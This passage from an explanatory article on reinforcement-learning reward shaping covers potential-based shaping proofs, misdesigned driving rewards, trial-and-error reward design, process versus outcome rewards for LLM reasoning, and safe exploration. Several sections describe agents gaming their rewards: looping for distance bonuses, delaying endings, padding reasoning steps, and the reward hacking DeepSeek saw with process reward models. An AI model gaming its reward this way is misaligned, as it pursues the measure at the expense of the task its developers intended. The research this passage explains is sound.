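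With a step size of 0.5 and the distance potential from the table, the shaped learner starts at 0 for "Gate, east". On the first fall in the yard it receives −10 + 2 = −8, so its estimate drops by 4, to −4. The other learner starts at −2 and receives −10, so its error is −10 − (−2) = −8 and its estimate also drops by 4, to −6. Their estimates for "Gate, south" are still 0 and −2, so both learners rate south 4 points above east.

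The proof extends this to any update. The shaped learner gets γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) through its reward, and the other learner gets the same quantity through its old estimates. Most ways of choosing actions, such as taking the best-rated action or, with probability ε, a random one, depend only on the differences between estimates in a state, so under them the two learners behave identically.

Wiewiora concluded that when an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, engineers could fill the table with the potentials at the start and leave the reward alone. He thought shaping might still have advantages for tasks with continuous states, where no such table exists.

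His result also explains how a potential can slow learning down. If the initial estimates are below the true values, finding the goal for the first time may take exponentially long, as in the corridor with 20 junctions. If they are above the true values and moves have fixed results, the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. An agent with such high estimates is called optimistic. Each move it tries turns out worse than estimated, so it lowers that estimate and turns to moves it hasn't tried yet. Adding a constant to all the potentials outside the end states changes how optimistic the agent is without changing the optimal policy.

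### Where a trip ends

The proof holds only if the last potential term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where it isn't. From a starting state with a potential of 0, an agent can move to either of two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first end state and 100 + 9 = 109 for the second, so the agent prefers the first, even though its original reward is lower. This happens for any γ above 10/99.

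Setting the potential to 0 at every end state restores the correct choice. Grześ had earlier suggested skipping the shaping reward on the final move, but that fails because the states just before the end can have the same imbalance. The potential of 9 at Klassen's goal did no harm only because every walk ended there and there was no discounting.

Many training runs also stop after a fixed number of moves, wherever the agent is. Grześ treats the last state as an end state for that run, with a potential of 0, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other runs. In tasks with several agents, shaping each agent's reward with potentials preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. But a nonzero potential at the end of a run can create a new equilibrium.

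Even a flat bonus can change the goal. Suppose an engineer gives the agent 1 extra point per move, with γ = 0.9. In a task that never ends, this bonus fits the theorem because, with Φ = −10 in every state, each move earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. In a task that ends, the end state must have a potential of 0, so the last move would have to earn 0 + 10 = 10, which is the discounted value of collecting 1 point per move forever. If the engineer leaves out this final 10, the agent has a reason to put off finishing.

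*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards that language models write for other agents, also warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer trips or delayed endings. A one-time milestone bonus can't accumulate in this way, though it can still change which route the agent prefers.

### Potentials that change, and advice about actions

An engineer may want to improve the potential while the agent is learning. Suppose the potential of B drops from −2 to −5 while the robot is standing there. The two terms for B no longer cancel, because the robot entered under the old value and leaves under the new one. On the safe route, this adds 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 to the return.

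Devlin and Kudenko solved this in 2012 by indexing each potential by time, so that the value used on arriving in a state is also used on leaving it, and the terms cancel again. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result. It takes its potentials from a model that interprets both images and text, and keeps improving them throughout training. Wiewiora's shortcut doesn't work when potentials change, because a table of estimates has only one set of starting values.

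The agent's own value estimates are an obvious source of changing potentials, since they should move towards V* as it learns. Adamczyk and colleagues tried this in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025). *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports that it helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. The mixed result is unsurprising, because early in training the estimates mostly reflect their starting values.

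Advice often concerns actions, such as "go south at the gate", and a potential for each state can't express that directly. Researchers have therefore used potentials Φ(s, a) that also depend on the action. The sums still cancel, but the remainder is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. Suppose an adviser gives "Gate, south" a potential of 20 and everything else 0. The safe route is then worth 7.29 − 20 = −12.71 and the fall −10, so a robot that picks the higher value falls down the stairwell, even though the advice favored the safe route. To avoid this, the robot has to add Φ(s, a) back to its learned estimates before it compares them, which restores the values 7.29 and −10.

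*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work that followed. In 2015, Harutyunyan and co-workers proposed a way to convert any reward that depends on the current state and action into a changing potential of this kind. In 2022, Behboudian and co-workers showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. They proposed another method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, which fades the shaping reward to zero before training ends, so the agent finishes by learning from R alone.

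### When the same move leads somewhere else

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), a paper about inferring rewards from demonstrations, describes another problem with writing a shaping reward as a function of state and action. If every action in a state has one fixed result, an engineer can compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in advance and store it in a table by state and action. The table is correct only while those results stay the same.

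In the row of four states, suppose the agent has two buttons, right and left, and pressing left in the first state leaves it where it is. The table gives +3 for pressing right in the first state. Now suppose someone swaps the buttons' wiring, so that pressing right in the first state also leaves the agent where it is. The agent still receives 3 from the table and loses the usual 1, so it can press right forever and gain 2 each time.

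This is consistent with the theorem, which requires F to depend on the state the agent actually reaches. Staying in the first state doesn't change the potential, so the correct shaping reward is 0 and each press should earn −1. The table matched the formula on every move with the old wiring but doesn't with the new wiring, so it is no longer a potential-based shaping reward. An engineer can avoid the problem by storing Φ and computing the difference from the states visited. Fu and co-authors' method therefore learns the potential separately, so they can discard it before using the reward elsewhere. The same mistake can occur when an engineer copies a reward table from a simulator to a machine that moves differently.

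### The same optimum can be harder to reach

The theorem covers which policy is best, but an agent may never find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential affects learning. Their simulated agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with a single opening blocks the way, and stepping into lava ends the attempt. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 window of squares. It learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy in small steps.

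The experiment compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other on the length of the shortest open path. Each combination had 10 runs of 3 million steps. The scores below are success averaged over all of training, so 1 would mean success from the beginning.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
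|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped with lava because it led the agent to the opening. Without shaping, the agent soon learned to avoid lava, but it often ran out of time before finding the way through. With a wall, the unshaped agent already did well, so shaping could add little. The advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant in the first row but clearer in the second.

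Khabibullaev and Dandekar also trained 20 agents with a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for increasing it, much like the reward in the bicycle experiment. None of these agents learned the task. Moving back and forth between two squares forever earned about 2 in discounted bonus, while reaching the goal earned a reward of at most 1. When the agents followed their highest-rated actions, they moved in loops in almost every test.

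The potentials also caused more trips to end in lava early in training, which the theorem permits. With the 7 × 7 view, 53 percent of trips in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential and 29 percent under the shortest-path potential, compared with 22.5 percent without shaping. This happened because the potentials are negative and end states must have a potential of 0, so entering any end state earns a positive shaping reward. In the parcel yard, stepping into the stairwell earned a shaping reward of 2, while the correct move south earned −0.7, but the −10 for falling outweighs that. Lava carried no such penalty, and halfway across the grid a step into it immediately earned about 0.5, against at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The loss from stepping into lava shows up only over the whole trip, which an untrained agent can't yet predict. A robot in a real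 yard would have fallen more often while learning the same optimal policy.

Negative potentials also reward waiting. A robot that stays at the gate earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 each time. This seemed to be why 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs with a wall and the 5 × 5 view never learned. In those runs, trips that ran out of time collected more total reward before discounting than trips that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised the potentials so that waiting earned a negative reward, but 2 of 10 new runs still failed, and they don't know why. Their tasks are small and they used one set of PPO settings, so the failure rates may not apply to other agents.

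### Curiosity and the final bill

It is harder to apply the theorem to shaping rewards for exploration, because they depend on the agent's whole history. For example, random network distillation rewards an agent for reaching situations that a neural network predicts badly, usually because they are unfamiliar. It helps in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. It also encourages the agent to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls", because risky situations remain hard to predict.

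Forbes and colleagues tested several ways to keep this curiosity reward from changing the optimal policy. One method, which Forbes and others had proposed earlier, lets the agent collect curiosity rewards throughout a trip and subtracts them all at the end. Because of discounting, the subtraction must be much larger than the rewards it cancels. With γ = 0.99, cancelling 1 point 1,000 moves later takes about 23,000 points. They ran each of the method's two versions once, and the agent never scored in either run. Subtracting each reward one move later worked better but still did worse than plain curiosity. Fading the curiosity reward to zero worked well at first, but performance fell sharply as the reward ran out halfway through training.

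One method corrects the curiosity reward only when it would change whether an action seems better or worse than the current policy. The agent estimates its future game score and its future curiosity reward separately. If an action is worse than the current policy for the score, but adding curiosity would make it seem at least as good overall, the method reduces the curiosity reward until it no longer does. If an action is at least as good for the score, but adding curiosity would make it seem worse, the method increases the reward. A version that phased in these corrections during training outperformed plain curiosity by a statistically significant margin over 20 runs each.

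Forbes and colleagues prove that some of the shaping rewards their method allows can't be written as differences in potential. This is compatible with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, which applies to shaping rewards fixed without knowledge of the task. The new method uses such knowledge, in the form of estimates of the task's values. Its guarantee depends on those estimates being accurate and on training settling on a policy that no small change would improve, and neither is certain early in training.

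Bahrpeyma (2026) surveys twelve families of adaptive methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and finds that researchers have not settled how quickly a shaping reward can change before it makes the learner unstable. Two common engineering shortcuts, rescaling rewards during training and reusing stored experiences, add to the problem. A stored reward may contain a potential that has since changed.

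Language models can now supply potentials too. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes using a model's judgement as Φ, so that bad advice can't change the optimal policy. The paper acknowledges that a bad potential can still slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states. Its pilot left out the shaping reward to save computing time, so it didn't test whether the model's advice helps. *PGPO* (2026) applies the idea of potentials to agents that take many turns to complete a task. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, then uses the differences between potentials to assign credit to each step. The 1999 proof does not automatically cover this method, because the differences enter the learning update as credit instead of being added to the reward, and the estimated potentials change with the data.

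## How engineered rewards fail in practice

Few engineers who shape rewards use potentials. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and were confident that 13 used shaping. The shaping rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes or straying from the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten had published its full reward function, discount factor, step length and stopping rules, so they worked mostly by writing to the authors. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping reward from the reward for the goal or gave any reason to think that the shaping left the optimal policy unchanged.

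The rewarded habits are usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Similarly, one of the papers, about a racing video game, reported that its car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so didn't take the best path.

### A crash that scores better than staying parked

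One way to test a reward function is to take two trips, one of which everyone would prefer, and compare their total rewards. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example in which a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 point for a crash. A car that drives four stretches and then crashes gets a total of 3, which is higher than the 0 it would get by staying parked.

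Many published reward functions for driving score a crash above staying parked. The one for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, a car that crashes at 60 km/h halfway along a 1 km route earns 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. Its total is about 501, compared with 0 for staying parked. The same comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions they examined, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

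In CARLA, finishing the route earns a reward of 1,003, so a car that can drive safely still has a reason to avoid crashing. But most drivers face some risk of a crash, so we also need to know how high that risk can be under a given reward function before staying still has a higher expected reward than driving.

Knox and colleagues analyze the reward used in a 2018 paper by Isele and co-workers, in which a car learns to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 for every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which never moves reaches the 20-second time limit.

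| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Never moves | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

Compared with never moving, a safe crossing gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1, so it takes about 5 safe crossings (9.1 ÷ 1.8) to offset one crash. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even condition is 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p ≈ 0.835. Any driver who does better than this scores higher than a parked car. Since the crossing is only about 20 metres long, the break-even rate is roughly one crash every 110 metres.

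Knox and colleagues leave out discounting. Applying the paper's discount factor of 0.99 at every step raises the figure to nearly 7 safe crossings per crash. The paper also used a 60-second limit for intersections with blocked views. Under that limit, a car that never moves loses 3 points, and the figure falls to fewer than 2. The time limit may have been set only to keep training manageable, but it also changes how much danger is acceptable under the reward function. Raising the figure to 10,000 under the 20-second limit would require a collision penalty of about 18,000 instead of 10.

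Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine comes from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and the others come from research projects. The trained cars may have crashed much less often than the rewards allowed.

A practical argument for small crash penalties is that, with a penalty of 18,000, an untrained car may correctly learn that it drives too badly to set off, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting with a policy that can already drive or using a small collision penalty at first and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. The small early penalty would be temporary shaping, and the reward for the task itself would stay fixed.

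Even a reward for progress can be hard to design. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. If the reward is the fraction of the route covered, both services score the same on average. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the service that cancels. They suggest combining progress with safety, time and fuel by expressing them all in money. Governments already do this for some risks to life. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure for weighing small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million.

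### Tuning the reward to the learner

For eight of the driving papers, the authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward function, trained an agent, watched how it behaved, changed the weights and tried again. This is common outside driving too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

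Trial and error should catch obvious failures, such as the bicycle that rode in circles. But the engineer tests each reward with a particular algorithm and settings, so the reward may work well only with those. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

The test used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Eating relieves hunger for one step. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

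Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, training ten agents on each function under each setting. They ranked the functions by the true score agents accumulated over training, then compared the rankings across settings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rule's step size from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11. Knowing which rewards worked best under one setting barely helped predict which would work best under another.

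One of these functions gave −1 in every state except "neither hungry nor thirsty", which earned 0.1. In 1,000 further runs with each discount factor, agents scored an average of about 94,000 over training with 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99.

The results for the discount factor are hard to interpret, because changing it also changes which policy is optimal. Some rewards may have scored badly because they specified a different goal under the new discount. Changing the step size affects only how the agent learns, so the correlation of 0.11 is better evidence of overfitting.

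Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that people had written for the task. The correlation between the algorithms' results was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs, and 0.25 for the sixth. With so few functions, most of these correlations can't be distinguished statistically from zero. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions in this grid was the unshaped true score, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

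Overfitting a reward function to one algorithm makes comparisons with others unfair. A second algorithm tested with the same reward may do worse only because researchers tuned the reward while working on the first. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the problem and another that researchers can adjust for each algorithm.

### What experts wrote when someone was watching

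Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American research universities to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty while thinking aloud. Most were doctoral students, but seven were undergraduates. Anyone who had passed a course covering reinforcement learning in depth counted as an expert. In hour-long sessions, participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They could earn a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

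Every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, but 97 percent of participants shaped the reward. Booth and colleagues checked each participant's final reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's true score with that of the best policy for the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards passed, but only 47 percent passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53 percent of participants wrote a reward that failed to specify the task in at least some layouts.

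Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted. This means that one of their earlier rewards did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of the final choices may still have been the best for the agents they were training.

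The most common mistake was to judge each state on its own. Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants did this, while only 30 percent mentioned that the agent adds rewards up over time. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. This produced the following rewards:

- neither hungry nor thirsty: 1
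- hungry but not thirsty: 0.3
- thirsty but not hungry: −0.35
- hungry and thirsty: −1

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. In a 4 × 4 grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and then walks back thirsty. It earns about 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps. It could have earned up to 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 by staying at the water. Most trips go worse than this, because the chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food is about 61 percent.

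The participant's four numbers make sense as a rough guess at how well placed the agent is in each state, which makes them closer to values than to rewards. The theorem on potentials gives a safe way to use them. If the participant had kept the true score as the reward and used the four numbers as potentials, set to 0 at the end of the run, staying at the water would have earned nothing extra without discounting, and the best policy would still have been to eat.

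The study covers one small task with a known true score, and an hour is much less time than an engineer would normally have. But Hungry Thirsty is also far simpler than driving a car, and Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts made the same mistake when they trained agents by giving feedback.

### How much training depends on shaping

Engineers have good reason to shape rewards, because some agents learn nothing otherwise. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) tested this in *Position* on simulated robots from a standard collection of tasks. They use the term "environment shaping" for all the adjustments that make a task easier to learn. Besides adding rewards, engineers choose what the robot observes, how its outputs control the motors, where attempts start, and when to stop a failed one.

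Park and colleagues removed one of these adjustments at a time and retrained the robot. They scored every trained policy in a version of the task without any shaping, so a policy couldn't score well just by collecting shaping rewards. Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared between robots.

| Training set-up | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shaping kept | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
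| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Unprocessed motor commands | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Unprocessed observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early stopping | 0 | 705 | −43 |

Shaping the reward was essential for the hand but only moderately useful for the humanoid. With a sparse reward, the hand scored zero and the four-legged robot did far worse than with a shaped one. The humanoid kept about 69 percent of its score, and it lost much more when Park and colleagues changed its observations or motor commands instead.

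Some of the shaping didn't help. The four-legged robot did about as well without early stopping, and the hand's score more than tripled, to 141,155, when it trained on a single goal position instead of a range. Training on a single position also made it easier to match the test, which used the unshaped goal.

These experiments may exaggerate how much robots need shaped rewards. Engineers presumably chose the observations, motor commands and stopping rules while training with the shaped reward, so those choices may suit that reward, much as the rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiments suited particular learners. A team that designed everything around the sparse reward from the start might get better results than those in the second row. Park and colleagues found some support for this, because improving one part of the set-up at a time often led to a poor combination that could be fixed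 only by changing several parts at once.

They also tried to automate the work with Eureka, a system that has a language model write and revise the code. Using GPT-4, Eureka wrote a reward for the four-legged robot that scored 0.986, slightly above the human design's 0.973. When it had to design the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196. Newer language models may do better.

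Engineers can use shaping and still check how it affects progress toward the goal. Knox recommends first writing a reward for the goal alone, then adding a separate shaping reward if the agent needs one. The engineer should plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return falls, the agent is collecting the shaping reward at the expense of the goal.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

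The same choice comes up when developers train language models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it is a sparse reward for the task. A process reward also scores the intermediate steps, usually with a second neural network called a process reward model, so it is dense and guides the model towards the answer.

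The Chinese company DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, which learned from simple rules that checked the answer and format of each response. On the AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. The model could already solve some problems before this training, so unlike the robot hand, it had successes to learn from at the start.

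DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of reasoning, but decided against them for several reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, while human labels are too slow to produce at scale. DeepSeek also found that training against these models leads to reward hacking, and retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the process. It still considered them useful for ranking finished answers.

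That last point is consistent with earlier results in favour of process reward models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used one to choose the best of many finished solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers. But the model that wrote the solutions wasn't learning from the process reward model's scores, so it couldn't adapt to errors in them.

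Adding up step scores rewards padding even if the judge is accurate. If the judge gives 0.9 to every correct step, a sound five-step solution earns 4.5, and adding ten correct but pointless restatements raises the total to 13.5. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this kind of padding. One of their remedies was to reward the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that most of the terms cancel in the sum, as they do in potential-based shaping.

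Later work has made process rewards more useful. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, scored the rest of a solution by its worst step instead of by the sum of its steps, so padding could no longer raise the score. Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. With the worst-step rule, their models matched the results of outcome rewards in about 30 percent as many training steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoided the cost of labeling steps by deriving step scores from a model that they kept updating with final-answer results alone. Their models learned faster than models trained on outcomes only. *PGPO* (2026) also avoids plain sums, by using differences in potential.

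These results weaken DeepSeek's objections, though they come mostly from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Outcome rewards also have a weakness, because they give full reward to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. In *Solving Math Word Problems With Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on the steps and feedback on the final answer led to similar rates of wrong answers on school-level problems. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated it.

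## Why trial and error in the real world is unsafe

Getting the reward right doesn't make learning safe. In the parcel yard, −10 for the stairwell was a good reward, but the robot still had to fall before its estimate for that move changed. In a real yard, the owner would have had to pay for the damage.

The case against learning this way in the real world rests on four premises:

- An agent without prior knowledge learns that an action is bad by taking it.
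- Some real actions do grave or permanent harm, and the harm comes before the lesson.
- Learning takes many trials.
- The agent cannot tell in advance which actions are the harmful ones.

If all four are true, an agent that learns from native rewards will do serious harm while it learns, probably more than once. All four are true of the bare Q-learning robot in the yard. But engineers can weaken each of them, and most of the disagreement is about by how much.

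### One fatal action in ten

Suppose an agent chooses among ten actions at every step, and one of them destroys it. It takes its best-rated action 95 percent of the time and picks at random from all ten the other 5 percent. Even if the fatal action is never the best-rated one, the agent picks it at random with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 at each step, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Half of such agents are destroyed within about 140 steps.

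A trap is a state from which the agent, or whatever it has harmed, cannot recover. The stairwell wasn't a trap, because somebody always carried the robot back up.

An engineer might respond by making the agent explore less over time. The table compares the constant 5 percent exploration rate with two schedules that lower it.

| Chance of a random action at step t | Average random actions in a million steps, if it lasts that long | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives a million steps |
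|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.7% | practically never |
| 1/t | 14 | 47% | 24% |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 84% | 84% |

With 1/t, the number of random actions keeps growing slowly, and the chance of survival falls towards zero. With 1/t², the agent has a good chance of surviving forever, but only because it makes, on average, fewer than two random choices in total. It therefore never learns what most of the ten actions do. Under any schedule that keeps the agent trying all ten actions forever, it is certain to take the fatal one eventually.

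### Safe exploration as a research problem

Researchers call work on this problem safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five problems that need more work, but describes it as arguably the most studied of the five. The paper contrasts Atari games, where a bad action loses some points, with robot helicopters, which can crash. The usual exploration methods, such as picking actions at random or treating whatever the agent hasn't tried as promising, make no attempt to avoid danger. More purposeful exploration could be even worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can do more damage than one that makes occasional random moves.

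They also suggested building a set of toy environments with different kinds of pitfall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents such a set, built at DeepMind. In one environment, a robot has to cross an island to a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The robot isn't waterproof, so stepping into the water breaks it and ends the attempt. At every step it also receives its distance from the nearest water, which is enough information to stay dry from the beginning.

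Leike and colleagues trained two well-known learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Both ignored the distance to the water because neither had a mechanism for using it as a safety limit. We can therefore learn little from this result about algorithms designed for safety, but it does show that information about a danger doesn't help unless something makes the agent act on it. The robot could step into the water that many times only because the program restarted it after each mistake.

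The island has no people the robot could hurt, so that example leaves out a lot too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases that fit their definitions, and looks for aspects of each case that the technical frameworks don't address.

### Learning from someone else's trials

Agents, like people, can learn about many dangers without experiencing them. An engineer can record an expert doing the task and train the agent to copy what the expert did. Amodei and colleagues thought this might remove the need for exploration in some tasks. In others, the agent could use the copied behaviour as a baseline and stray only a little from it.

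In the yard example, suppose someone drives the robot along the safe route four times and the robot applies its usual learning rule. Its estimate for going south from the gate rises above 0, while its estimate for going east stays at 0. The robot now prefers south, and it learned this without falling down the stairs.

But the robot still has not learned that east is dangerous. If someone leaves a bin on square A, the robot can no longer move south. If it only exploits, it will push against the bin indefinitely, because its value estimate for moving south shrinks with each attempt but never drops below 0. If it explores, it will eventually go east. Experts avoid fatal actions, so recordings of experts seldom contain any, and the agent learns the good route but not the dangers around it.

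Expert demonstrations show an agent how to act in the situations they cover, so few agents need to start with no knowledge and learn everything by trial and error. Trial and error is still dangerous when the agent reaches a situation the expert never encountered, or when we want it to outperform the expert, which requires trying something the expert didn't.

### Warnings from milder harm

Serious harm often has a milder form, and an agent might learn from that first. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how a novice learns to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The pilot spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, puts it back down, and repeats this a little higher each time. While practising the controls, the pilot stays low enough to land safely if the motor is switched off. A crash from 50 metres would still destroy the helicopter,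 but by the time it flies that high, the pilot has made most of the beginner's mistakes near the ground.

This works if trouble increases gradually as the learner pushes further, which it doesn't always do. In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) taught a real robot leg to hop as fast as possible. The leg hung from a boom, and its policy had just two settings, the centre and the size of the hip's swing. The reward was the leg's average speed, or zero if it did something that might damage it, such as landing on its ankle.

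Heim and colleagues mapped the reward across the whole range of settings and found a cliff close to the best ones, where the reward dropped suddenly from high to zero. Beyond the cliff, settings with a large swing tended to make the leg crash violently and damage the hardware. A learner that gradually improves its speed therefore gets rising rewards, which don't reflect the danger, until it is close to the edge. A slightly too large change in settings can then take it over.

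They then made the task easier by reducing the robot's weight from 600 grams to 415. At this weight, 46 percent of the settings earned some reward, compared with 20 percent at full weight, so the learner was much more likely to start with one that did. Successful runs typically began at 415 grams, moved to 505 and then to full weight, and took around 10 minutes.

Lessons from the lighter legs applied only partly to the heavier ones. The best settings for the lightest leg earned almost no reward at full weight, which is why Heim and colleagues needed the intermediate stage. The cliff stayed close to the best settings but ran in a different direction at each weight, so a learner that had found it with the light leg would not know exactly where it was with the heavy one. Heim and colleagues knew its location because they had mapped it. They had also chosen a swing slower than the fastest available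 because faster swings, though they performed better, failed more violently.

### A lesson every 90 million miles

Sharing lessons across a fleet of robots can make trial and error safer when the same mistake would recur in the same form. If one parcel robot falls down a stairwell, the owner can block that move on every other robot the same afternoon. Each kind of harm might then have to happen only once, and it would matter much less that learning takes many trials. Sharing works poorly when serious harm is rare and no two cases are alike, as on the roads.

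The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that 39,345 people died on US roads in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven. Fatal crashes kill about 1.09 people on average, so there is one roughly every 91 million miles. An agent that drove as safely as the average American and learned only from fatal crashes would have to drive about 9 billion miles to learn from a hundred of them, and those crashes would kill around 109 people.

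*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. Based on the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5 percent chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

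The last column below uses their imaginary fleet of 100 cars, which drive day and night at 25 miles an hour and cover about 22 million miles a year.

| Aim | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Experience one fatal crash | 91 million | 4 |
| Show a death rate no worse than human drivers', with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Learn from a hundred fatal crashes | 9.1 billion | 415 |

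The two largest figures are close because estimating a rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 96 events, which is nearly our hundred. Miles without crashes help a developer demonstrate safety but teach nothing to an agent that learns from crashes.

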